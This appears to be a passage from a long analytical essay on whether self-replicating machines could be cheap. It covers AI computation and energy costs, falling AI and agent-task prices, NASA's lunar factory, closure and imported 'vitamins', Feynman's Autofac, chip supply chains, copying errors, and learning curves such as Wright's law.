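Slowness saves power, but it saves little energy. A year of thought at the middle estimate takes 32 billion joules whether the machine spends it in one year or in a thousand. Chips do use less energy per operation at lower speeds, though only up to a point, because transistors leak current even when they do nothing. How much this matters depends on the size of the machine:

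| Replicator | Energy to make the body | One year of thought, as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams, at Phoenix's 500 MJ/kg | 15 million joules | About 2,100 times as much |
| 500 tons, at the figure for steel | 10 trillion joules | 0.3 per cent |

The AI accounts for a negligible share of a large machine's energy use, but it could account for nearly all of a tiny machine's, in which case making the assembler more efficient would save little. A designer who wants the smallest possible replicator therefore has the strongest reason to minimize the AI's computation.

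A machine that thinks a thousand times slower than a person can plan a mine, but it is too slow to respond to some events, such as a falling load. Simple automatic controls could handle most of these events, as reflexes do in animals. The machine also ages while it thinks, and radiation may damage its memory before it has worked out how to repair itself.

### Does a replicator need general AI?

Bacteria copy themselves without thinking, and Phoenix's nanofactory would run on a fixed file of instructions. Both depend on surroundings that supply the right materials in the right form. The probe Freitas designed in 1980 had to work from raw materials, but it needed only what Armstrong and Sandberg call "basic AI".

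*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) sorts probes by how much they have to work out for themselves. An "Explorer" follows a mission planned in advance, at a star already studied by telescope, and can make spare parts from designs it carries. According to the paper, existing methods were good enough for this. A "Philosopher" handles conditions that nobody foresaw and can use local resources to build copies of itself. A "Founder" prepares a habitat for humans, and an "Ambassador" deals with any aliens. Self-copying comes with the Philosopher because a probe that relies on local resources at an unfamiliar star will meet conditions its designers didn't plan for.

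Hein and Baxter score an AI by its expected reward, averaged over the environments it might meet. An Explorer's score goes to zero as the new environment becomes less like the ones in its training data. Making it able to build more things doesn't help, since its available actions still come from the same training. Their proof mostly restates the assumption that an Explorer can't adapt, and large models trained since 2018 cope with novelty much better than the image-recognition systems Hein and Baxter had in mind. But a replicator with a completely fixed program would probably fail the first time it encountered an unfamiliar ore.

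General AI doesn't have to run all the time, or be on board at all. A signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and come back, and about an hour at most for the asteroid belt, so a factory at either could get instructions for fixing a jammed drill from a data centre on Earth. A machine would need its own AI on board only at another star, where the nearest round trip takes eight and a half years. Even there, the AI could be switched off most of the time. A one-kilowatt AI that ran for one hour in every hundred would average ten watts. Once one replicator had solved a problem, it could also radio the solution to the others, so part of the computation would be shared, as with Hall's broadcast instructions.

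### Falling prices for the same ability

Nobody runs a self-replicating machine yet, so today's AI prices are for other work, mostly answering questions and writing software. They still show whether costs are rising or falling.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the annual fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest.

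Energy use has fallen too. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines, down 33-fold in a year. A human brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds. But the median prompt is short, and a program that works on its own for hours uses far more.

Training has also become more efficient, though this lowers the development cost more directly than the running cost. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability, C, and related it to the computation that went into training, F:

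C = k·ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of models that each used a single training recipe. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

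That sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three families gave different values of k, and if extra computation helps less than assumed, the same rise in b represents a larger saving in computation. The estimated range is from no improvement to 50-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold, based on the most efficient model to reach each level of ability. That result depends heavily on a few starting points, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used an unusually large amount of computation for the ability it reached. Almost any later model looks efficient compared with these starting points.

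The best recent evidence on the size of training runs comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) states that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. In a discussion thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Someone replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

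At 10¹² operations per joule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 28 million kilowatt-hours, or $2.8 million of electricity. Renting the chips would cost about $90 million, since a B200 working at 40 per cent of its peak would need about 31 million hours at $3 an hour. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the training run takes as much energy as 8,000 brains use in that time.

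But the training doesn't have to be repeated for each copy, so $90 million spread over a million replicators is $90 each. The full cost would recur only if a machine had to retrain its AI from scratch in an unfamiliar place, which would take more than 3,000 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The $90 million excludes the failed experiments and salaries behind the final run, which are also part of the development cost.

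### Why total spending keeps rising

The industry's spending looks strange if AI is getting so cheap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion of the total. This isn't an annual bill, since some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the money has nothing to do with data centres. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the amount the companies had already spent by July at over $1 trillion and expected 2026 to add $745 billion.

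Total spending is the price of a unit of work multiplied by the number of units people buy, so it rises whenever the number of units grows faster than the price falls. If demand varies as the price to the power −1.5, for example, a tenfold fall in price multiplies demand by about 32 and spending by more than three. Spending has risen this way with many technologies, which suggests that customers find the cheaper product useful, not that each unit has become expensive.

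The best models do more computation for each task than older ones did, partly because they produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and this pushes costs up. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose between three- and 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. In their example, the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. About half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending per run.

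Customers therefore pay more for the best models than for adequate ones. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, calls this "model-year" pricing, in which older abilities quickly become cheaper while the newest stay expensive because they take more computation.

Running and repairing a replicator is a fixed job, so the AI only has to be good enough to do it. Once a model can do the job, the owner can wait for models with that ability to become cheap. The owner would need to keep buying the best models only if other people's replicators were competing for the same asteroid. Nobody has shown how capable a model the job needs. If the best models of 2026 can't do it, the first AI that can will probably be expensive to run, and it will become cheap only some years later.

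Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of data on the industry, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that each unit of computing could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before.

The $3 trillion is more relevant to the fifth premise, that others will have paid for development. Others are paying to develop AI, much as Tipler expected, and a future probe builder will be able to use the results. In the meantime, anyone who wants chips for a replicator has to outbid other customers, so the market price may stay well above what a chip costs to make and power.

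### Long tasks

Running a replicator would be a very long task, so the cost of long tasks matters more than the cost of answering a question. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord pointed out that almost nobody was measuring the cost of long tasks. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of software tasks that an AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. This "time horizon" had grown exponentially for seven years, while models had become about 4,000 times larger and the amount of text they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold.

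Ord divided the cost of a task by its length in human hours to get an hourly rate he could compare with an engineer's $120. Each model was cheaper than the engineer at its most economical task length, costing from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The rate rose sharply near the longest tasks a model could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour ones, and o3 reached $350 an hour. The customer would be paying those higher rates for work that fails half the time. Ord saw "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but noted that the chart covered few models and that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older, more expensive model.

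Ord's method probably makes long tasks look too expensive. METR's chart shows how the time horizon changes with a spending cap on each task. A cap high enough to give a two-hour horizon must also pay for some much longer tasks that the model completes, but Ord divides the whole cap by two hours. Most successful runs cost far less than the cap. In METR's records, priced at public rates, successful runs near a model's horizon typically cost around 3 per cent of what a person would charge, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Models may succeed mainly on the easier tasks of a given length, so 3 per cent is probably too low for the work as a whole. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents will soon cost more than engineers.

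In the same records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. An engineer at $120 an hour would charge $120 to $240.

To see how much supervision could add on a larger job, suppose a company wants to rewrite a big program, which would take ten engineers a year. That is 20,000 hours of work, at a cost of $2.4 million. Agents would do it for $72,000 at 3 per cent of the human price, or for $260,000 at the $13 an hour that GPT-5 cost on 45-minute tasks. If one engineer spent four months dividing the job into short tasks and checking the results, that would add $80,000, bringing the total to between 6 and 14 per cent of the human cost. The four months are a guess, and a job that is hard to divide could need far more supervision. Software is also a favourable case, because an agent can test its work in seconds and easily undo its mistakes, whereas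 a replicator's AI could not easily recover from ruining its only drill.

If a tenth of the $260,000 went on electricity, which is also a guess, the agents in this example would draw 89 kilowatts on average over the four months, compared with 200 watts for ten human brains. A replicator that needed that much AI around the clock would use about $78,000 of electricity a year at Earth prices, which a state could easily afford but a household could not. In orbit near the Earth, about 220 square metres of solar panels could power the AI, a small addition to a 500-ton factory.

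## Would the rest of a self-replicating machine be cheap too?

Even if its AI and assembler were cheap to run, a replicator would still have to dig up rock, separate the elements, collect energy, shed heat and move heavy objects. Drexler's factory starts from clean hydrocarbons, which a replicator on an asteroid would have to make itself.

How much rock it needs depends on what it is made of. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the self-replicating lunar factory that NASA studied in 1980, give a formula for the mass of soil that a chemical plant has to process for each kilogram of finished machine. For a single element,

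R = O/(E·I)

where O is the element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers, which they set at 93 per cent. If the plant takes every element from the same soil, the element with the highest R sets the figure for the whole machine.

Even a very efficient assembler could be expensive to supply with raw material in some places. For a machine made of diamond, R would be very high on the Moon, where the soil is only about 100 parts per million carbon. Each kilogram of machine would take nearly 11 tonnes of soil. Heating that soil to 1,000°C to release the carbon would take roughly 11,000 megajoules, unless the plant recovered some of the heat, while Phoenix's nanofactory would need only 500 megajoules to do the building. On an asteroid with 3 per cent carbon, the same kilogram would take 36 kilograms of rock.

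### NASA's lunar factory and the last few per cent

NASA's factory would land on the Moon as a 100-ton seed. Robots would spend the first year levelling the ground, melting soil with focused sunlight to make basalt slabs for a floor 120 metres across, and putting up a roof of solar cells. Other robots would then carry soil to a chemical plant, which would supply workshops that make and assemble parts. The factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year, using about 1.7 megawatts of power.

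General AI and an assembler could replace the computers and most of the workshops, but would not replace the mining robots, the solar roof or much of the chemical plant. The chemical plant is hard to shrink. The smallest practical unit for dissolving lunar minerals in acid weighs about a tonne, and the seed carries two slightly larger ones.

At 1.7 megawatts, the factory would use about 540 megajoules for each kilogram it makes. This figure is rough, since estimates of the factory's power needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. But it is close to Phoenix's 500 megajoules, so ordinary machinery might copy itself with about as much energy per kilogram as a nanofactory. If so, the main benefits of an assembler would be small size, speed and better closure.

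Freitas and Zachary say closure requires the factory to be able to make its parts from local matter, power the work, and control it. They ask whether it can make every kind of part, enough of each, and all of them fast enough.

Making every kind of part is difficult because each machine added to make one has parts of its own. If a factory can't make bearings, its designers can add a grinder. The grinder needs abrasive wheels, so they add a kiln, which needs heating elements. If each part requires *a* new parts on average, the full list is 1/(1 − *a*) times as long as the original. It doubles if *a* is 0.5, grows tenfold if *a* is 0.9, and never ends if *a* is 1 or more. The list does end, since the world economy makes all its own machines, but nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could make all its own parts.

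Rare elements cause a similar problem. Freitas and Zachary compared three recipes for a factory built from lunar soil. A recipe with the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, one based on 28 common industrial materials would need 1,631, and their own 18-element design would need 45. But all three could get 90 per cent of their mass from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. For a 100-ton factory with 84 elements, getting the last tenth of the mass raises the soil needed from at most 1,400 tons to nearly 300,000.

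They conclude that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent as vitamins than to make it in the factory. That makes sense for a few factories, but it limits the benefit of self-replication. If a factory makes a share C of its own mass, each kilogram of imports is enough for at most 1/(1 − C) kilograms of new factory, however many copies the owner makes. The limit is 10 kilograms at 90 per cent closure, 25 at 96 per cent and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent.

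Ellery estimates that launching a one-tonne seed would cost $2 billion. At that price, sending 5 tons of vitamins to the Moon for each new factory would cost $10 billion. Freitas and Zachary also calculate that output could exceed 4 billion tons a year after 18 years if all the factories work together on each new one. At 96 per cent closure, building that much new factory would require 160 million tons of imports a year.

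Energy closure depends on location. Sunlight is enough on the Moon, but a probe far from any star needs nuclear power. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* suggests that a replicator could use lunar materials to build reactors modelled on Magnox, an early British type that runs on natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant.

Information closure has become much easier to achieve since 1981. A full description of NASA's seed takes 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Controlling the factory was always the difficult part, and general AI would do that.

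### Other designs

Freitas's interstellar probe, also from 1980, carries a 433-ton seed, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 500 tons. At its destination, the seed would first grow into a large industrial complex and then build new starships, so each copy of the probe would take about 500 years. The 84-element recipe comes from this design. On soil like the Moon's, copying the seed alone would require digging up about 1.3 million tons.

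At the other extreme, the probe in Borgue and Hein's *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* weighs about 70 kilograms. Its five-kilogram printer would make metal parts from a clay of metal powder and binder. The probe would print its frame and mechanical parts from asteroid material, while its chips, sensors and solar cells would come from Earth. Borgue and Hein estimate it could make about 70 per cent of its own mass, but they don't say how quickly.

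The saving is much smaller than 70 per cent, because most of what the probe copies is its mining and printing equipment, which an ordinary probe doesn't need. Each copy uses 23 kilograms of parts from Earth, and an ordinary probe would weigh 25, so self-replication saves 2 kilograms per probe, or $28,000 at the paper's launch price of $14,000 a kilogram. Borgue and Hein put the break-even point at about 17 copies, although the masses they list suggest it is closer to two dozen. The break-even point falls to seven copies with 75 per cent closure and four with 90 per cent. These figures leave out development, which could easily cost more than self-replication saves on launches.

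Ellery's proposed lunar machine would print its own motors and use vacuum tubes instead of chips. The tubes would be made from nickel, tungsten, glass and a metal alloy called Kovar, all from lunar materials. By 2017 Ellery's group had printed motor cores but no electronics. It had also built a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small rover around obstacles.

Ellery's argument that growth outruns discounting rests on a simple formula. If each machine makes *m* copies per generation and keeps working, the population after *g* generations is (1 + m)ᵍ. With two copies every six months, there would be 1.6 million machines after six and a half years. (Ellery gets over 2 million by adding together the populations of successive generations, which counts the older machines repeatedly.)

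Such growth is profitable only if each machine earns more than it costs; otherwise, the losses multiply as fast as the machines. With complete closure, a copy costs its owner very little, but if each copy needed $100,000 of parts from Earth, the parts for 1.6 million copies would cost $160 billion. Ellery's case therefore depends on the vacuum tubes, or on something else that eliminates imports.

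The table also includes a design that the engineer Carl Feynman describes in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. A dash means the sources here give no figure.

| Design | Mass | Power | Time per copy | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 1.7 MW | 1 year | 90–95 per cent with imports, 100 per cent in principle |
| Freitas's interstellar probe | 433-ton seed | – | 500 years | Complete |
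| Borgue and Hein's probe | 70 kg | 18 m² of solar panels | – | About 70 per cent |
| Ellery's lunar machine | 1–10 tonnes | – | 6 months | Complete, using vacuum tubes |
| Feynman's Autofac | 50 kg | 3 kW | 5 weeks | About 92 per cent, once it has a steel mill |

### The Autofac and its starter pack

The Autofac is a metal shed about a metre across that contains a small two-armed robot, a milling machine, a lathe, an oven and other tools. AI in a distant data centre controls the robot over WiFi. Someone feeds in 60 kilograms of steel and other parts, and the Autofac builds a copy of itself in about a month. It can also make metal parts for sale.

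The five-week estimate starts from Feynman's calculation that a machinist would take about a year to build another machine shop. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size, which makes them five times faster by the same scaling rule that Drexler applied to molecular machines. The robot works around the clock, which gives another factor of four, but Feynman assumes it is half as fast as a person. Together, these factors make the work ten times faster, which reduces a year to about five weeks. Someone had earlier guessed that a machine shop would need five years to make most of another one, which the same adjustments would reduce to six months.

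Three kilowatts for five weeks is about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $250 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Steel makes up 92 per cent of the material, and lubricant and cutting fluid make up 6 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent, about a kilogram, is the "starter pack" of everything else, including electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and insulation.

Feynman would start with one machine on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. After a year there would be a thousand, which would begin building windmills and a steel mill. The mill shows how closure makes a replicator bigger. Small batches of molten steel lose heat too quickly, so Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible mill would supply 15,000 Autofacs. Two years later there would be a billion machines, with about a third of the world's industrial capacity. By then the plan would have used a billion starter packs, weighing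 a million tonnes in total, and about three million tonnes of lubricant.

Commenters objected that Feynman was measuring the wrong thing, because most of the effort goes into the starter pack. One suggested comparing the parts by price or by the number of people needed to make them. Steel is easy to shape, so a billion machines that shape steel might be worth much less than one would expect from their weight. Feynman agreed that the other parts are far more valuable per kilogram but stood by the proportions, which come from materials use in the US economy. The plan relies on mass production to make the packs cheaper.

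The commenters seem to be right about the cost. At a guessed price of $500, a pack with cameras, motor controllers and a radio would cost twice as much as the electricity and several times as much as the steel. A billion packs would cost $500 billion. That could still be a bargain for a third of the world's industry, but the owners would depend on electronics companies for every copy.

Another commenter asked why such a restricted machine should be cheaper than ordinary industry, which uses plastics and carbide cutting tools because they save money. Feynman replied that the aim is to copy quickly. A full-sized robotic machine shop would take 25 weeks to copy itself. In two years, one shop would grow into about 100 tonnes of machinery, and one Autofac into 50,000 tonnes. The Autofac can therefore be very wasteful, as long as its products are worth more than the materials it uses.

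Someone who had worked in a highly automated factory raised a more practical objection. The machines often ran for six hours unattended, but people still had to replace worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, spend up to an hour adjusting the machines afterwards, and clear tangles of metal shavings. The company had spent more than ten years trying to automate this work. In the same discussion, designing a system that could make almost any metal part was estimated to take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. At $120 an hour, that would cost $24 million to $240 million, not including the work needed to make wire, chemicals or chips.

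General AI should be able to do most of those jobs. Feynman designed the Autofac for a less capable AI, which would ask people for help when it got stuck and share the answer with every other machine. This works only if the number of new problems per machine falls faster than the number of machines grows, which Feynman calls "a hope and only a hope".

### The chips that the AI needs

A new factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. To print the finest patterns, it uses machines from the Dutch company ASML that each contain around 100,000 parts and cost roughly $200 million. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, more than NASA's whole lunar seed. The factory also needs extremely pure chemicals and specialised equipment from suppliers around the world.

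Such a factory also makes far more chips than one replicator could use. If it processes 600,000 silicon wafers a year and gets 20 large AI processors from each, it makes 12 million processors, enough for 1.2 million replicators with ten processors each. A single probe could not support its own chip factory, but an industry with millions of machines could, just as 15,000 Autofacs could support a steel mill.

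A replicator could make simpler chips, but then its AI would use much more power. Intel's 386 processor, from 1985, executed about 4 million instructions a second on two watts. Reaching the middle estimate for a human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 250 million of these chips and 500 megawatts. Chips designed only for arithmetic would do better. Running the AI a thousand times slower would reduce the requirement to 250,000 chips and half a megawatt, which NASA's factory could supply. But storing a one-terabyte model would still take about 30 million memory chips from that period. Even those chips would be hard to make on Baffin Island because, as a commenter on Feynman's post pointed out, they need dozens of exotic, very pure ingredients.

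Vacuum tubes would be far less efficient. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second on 150 kilowatts. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 1,600 times the power humanity uses. Ellery's circuits imitate neurons directly and would need many fewer tubes. But even a single one-watt tube for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would bring the total to 86 gigawatts. Tubes could operate a valve or steer a rover, but they couldn't run a general AI at a reasonable cost.

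The low running costs of today's AI depend on chips from the most complicated supply chain in the world. A replicator cut off from that supply chain would need an assembler, or some other compact way to make the chips.

If general AI arrives without the assembler, people could still get rich from self-replicating industry at home. Existing factories would go on making chips, and AI in data centres would direct the robots. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year assumes present-day production methods, not assemblers. The number of chips needed would depend on how much of the time each machine used a processor. If each machine needed one full time, a billion Autofacs would require $35 trillion of processors, at $35,000 each. If each needed one for only one hour in a hundred, ten million processors would be enough. These would cost $350 billion, and one large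 chip factory could make them in a year.

A probe at another star could not get more chips from home. It could carry spares, but each descendant would need a set, so a probe with 1,023 spare sets could have at most 1,023 descendants, far too few to explore a galaxy. To make its own chips without an assembler, the seed would have to start with crude ones and build up to better ones, using a large chemical industry that it also had to build. That might be possible over Freitas's 500 years, but a 30-gram payload could not do it.

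### Does industry need a billion people?

According to Beckstead's notes from their conversation, Charles Stross estimated that an industrial civilisation like ours probably needs at least a billion people, including those who work in manufacturing, science, education, entertainment and the systems that support people who aren't working. He found it very hard to see how a colony could replace all that with fewer than hundreds of thousands of people.

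Stross saw no insurmountable obstacle if people had advanced AI or could copy human minds into computers, though he wasn't sure that either is possible. AI would certainly reduce the number of people needed. A civilisation of machines would need no schools, farms or hospitals. One AI model can learn thousands of trades, and copying it takes only storage and processors. A replicator that makes one copy every few years needs a wide range of skills but not the labour of a billion people. A hundred AIs that switched between trades might be enough. If they ran on servers like today's, the servers would weigh under two tonnes, a small part of Freitas's 433-ton seed, and draw a few hundred kilowatts.

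Having an AI operate the equipment would not make it smaller, and one lithography machine weighs 180 tonnes. Better engineers might design a smaller one, and AI could supply many engineers. But one of Feynman's commenters expected a superintelligent AI to make the world economy more complex instead, because it could manage the complexity easily. It would then ship parts to Baffin Island rather than make everything there. That would probably be cheaper on Earth, but a probe has nowhere to get parts from.

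### Copying errors, wear and repair

Every copy also has to work well enough to make another one. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes would gradually deteriorate and die out. The idea comes from biology, where ribosomes make the proteins in new ribosomes, so a badly made ribosome may make even worse ones. If accuracy is below a threshold, errors build up until the cell can't make proteins, which biologists call an "error catastrophe". Living cells are normally above the threshold, where the error rate stabilizes.

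Kowald's simple model supposes that each copy of a probe works 95 per cent as well as its parent. After *n* generations its quality is S = 0.95ⁿ, and making the next copy takes

T = 425/(S − 0.1) years.

The first generation takes 500 years, and later ones take longer as quality falls. Copying stops after 45 generations, when quality reaches 10 per cent. If the probes travel at one per cent of light speed between stars five light years apart, they take 29,000 years to reach 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They never get past 225 light years.

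The result depends on the assumed loss of 5 per cent. In Kowald's model, a line of probes could last the roughly 20,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy in steps of five light years if the loss per copy were around 0.01 per cent. Kowald accepts that designers could avoid the problem entirely but thinks they wouldn't bother. Checking parts carefully takes time and equipment, and people who live for at most a few thousand years would rather have quick results from nearby stars. This would make long-lasting replicators unattractive to their makers, but not necessarily expensive.

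Errors in the instructions are very cheap to prevent. If one bit in a million goes wrong each time a machine copies the 272 billion bits that describe NASA's seed, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote on each bit leaves about one error. With five copies, the chance of any error is about three in a million, and all five fit in 170 gigabytes. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with less storage.

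Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, makes a similar point in reply to Sagan and Newman's fear of runaway probes. Computer memory loses its charge and has to be refreshed thousands of times a second, but uncorrected errors are rare. Wiley also notes that a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime as there are stars in the galaxy, yet many people never get cancer.

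But these arguments don't answer Kowald, who worries about badly made hardware and assumes that the software stays perfect. The better reply is that a machine doesn't have to inherit its parent's inaccuracy. When a commenter asked how much precision the Autofac would lose in each generation, Feynman pointed out that toolmakers learned to make precise tools from less precise ones between 1750 and 1840. For example, a worker can rub three rough metal plates together in pairs until every pair fits. All three pairs can fit only if the plates are flat, so the finished plates are flatter than anything used to make them. Ellery likewise relies on precise measurement and calibration. A replicator could also measure lengths against the wavelength of a laser, which is the same in every generation.

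The machine can also check the assembly. *Machines making other machines* (Levine 2005), a news report, describes self-replicating blocks at MIT that removed wrongly placed blocks by following a small set of rules. Real factories have far more parts, but most faults need only a test and a replacement part. If an Autofac makes seven copies before it wears out, the population keeps growing as long as more than one copy in seven works. A high failure rate would multiply the cost of each working machine, but it would not cause an error catastrophe unless faulty machines made faulty copies.

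Owners at home need fewer generations. After 20 doublings, the average machine is ten generations from the first, because older machines keep making copies too. Even with Kowald's loss of 5 per cent per generation, a machine in the tenth generation would take 1.7 times as long to copy itself as one in the first.

Some owners may not want their machines to be fully closed or independent. *To evolve or not to evolve*, by Ellery and Eiben, proposes giving lunar replicators error-correcting codes to stop them from evolving, as well as kill switches. One kill switch would control the supply of scarce materials such as tungsten and selenium, so that the machines could not multiply without permission. This would deliberately keep them dependent on vitamins.

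Wear limits how slowly a replicator can work. If it takes a time T to make its own mass and its parts last for an average time L, a share T/L of its output goes to spares. A factory that copies itself in a year and has parts that last ten years uses a tenth of its output this way. If T is longer than L, the replicator wears out faster than it can replace itself. Freitas's seed would therefore have to expand much faster than once every 500 years, unless its parts lasted for centuries. The same limit applies to a small probe that computes slowly to save power. If each copy took a thousand years, the probe's parts would have to last longer than that on average, or it would have to stop them from wearing while it computed.

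## Do new technologies become cheap once they exist?

The first working example of a technology is usually expensive, unreliable or both. People who expect general AI and assemblers to be cheap to run are therefore assuming that engineers will improve them a great deal, as they did computers. Other technologies show how often such improvement happens.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the total number built doubled. Under Wright's law, the cost of the *y*th unit is

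c(y) = c(1)·y^(−α)

so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical multiplier, which makes α about 0.32. Suppose the first replicator costs $1 billion to build, not counting research. A new one would cost $107 million after ten doublings, $11.5 million after 20, and $133,000 after 40. Learning at this rate would take a trillion copies to bring the price close to that of today's best humanoid robots.

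Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas of this kind on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the early years and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law did best, followed closely by a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

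The two laws are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar power output grew by 44 per cent a year for 30 years, doubling every 1.9 years. The cost of solar power fell by around 10 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent per doubling. Both laws fit these figures, so the data can't show whether costs fell because people made more panels or because time passed.

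Researchers tested a version of Wright's law that includes random variation on roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. Way and colleagues also report that for the vast majority of technologies, costs stay roughly constant after inflation, and only a select group improves exponentially. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which studied 53 technologies, found that rates of improvement vary widely even within such groups.

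The published samples probably make progress look more common than it is. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, which excludes most things that people tried and abandoned. Their forecasts also have wide margins of error. They expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

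Experts can also be too pessimistic. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Many of the models included a minimum cost for solar power, and the actual cost repeatedly fell below it.

### Why some designs improve slowly

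McNerney and colleagues explain the differences in speed with a simple model. A technology has *n* components, and changing any one of them also changes the costs of *d* − 1 others. An inventor picks a component at random, tries new versions of everything in its cluster, and keeps them only if the cluster's total cost falls. As the technology gets cheaper, a random change is less and less likely to be an improvement. After many attempts, cost follows Wright's formula with

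α = 1/(γ·d)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The number of components drops out, so a machine with a million parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each part affects equally few others.

Halving the cost takes 2^(γ·d) times as many attempts as the inventor has already made. If γ is 1, that means twice as many when every part is independent, eight times as many when each change affects three parts, and 1,024 times as many when it affects ten. In a real design, some parts have more connections than others. The part that improves most slowly eventually dominates the total cost, and progress stalls until somebody improves it.

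An assembler's huge number of parts is therefore not a problem in itself. Phoenix's nanofactory repeats one fabricator many times and joins standard cubes, which should keep *d* low. The chemistry is less favourable, since the Ottawa researchers had to change two parts of their tool together to make it remove silicon reliably. Self-copying adds more links, because a change to one part can also change the machines that make it. Standard parts and connections would remove some of these links, but probably not all.

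The model assumes blind trial and error, and McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better. General AI could be that designer, and it could also make many more attempts. But more attempts would help little if the parts stayed tightly connected. With ten linked parts, a thousand times as many attempts would only halve the cost. AI would reduce the cost more by finding a design with fewer links. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing real design charts with cost histories but didn't make the comparison, so the model's explanation is plausible but not established.

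### Cheap and expensive technologies

| Technology | What happened to its cost |
|---|---|
| Transistors | Fell by up to 40–50 per cent a year |
| DNA sequencing | Fell from about $95 million per human genome in 2001 to about $500 in 2022 |
| Solar panels | Fell more than a thousandfold after 1958 |
| Nuclear power | Rose, to roughly $16,000 per kilowatt for the newest American plant |
| Supersonic flight | About $12,000 for a transatlantic return ticket when Concorde retired in 2003 |
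| Antimatter | About $60 trillion a gram, by a NASA estimate from 1999 |

Physics would keep antimatter expensive even with perfect equipment. Making a gram of it also creates a gram of ordinary matter, and the energy in those two grams would cost $5 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Concorde had a milder version of this problem. Flying faster than sound creates extra drag, so the aircraft burned several times as much fuel per seat as a jumbo jet. Few airlines wanted it, and the manufacturers built only 20. At Wright's typical rate, the last would still have cost 38 per cent as much as the first.

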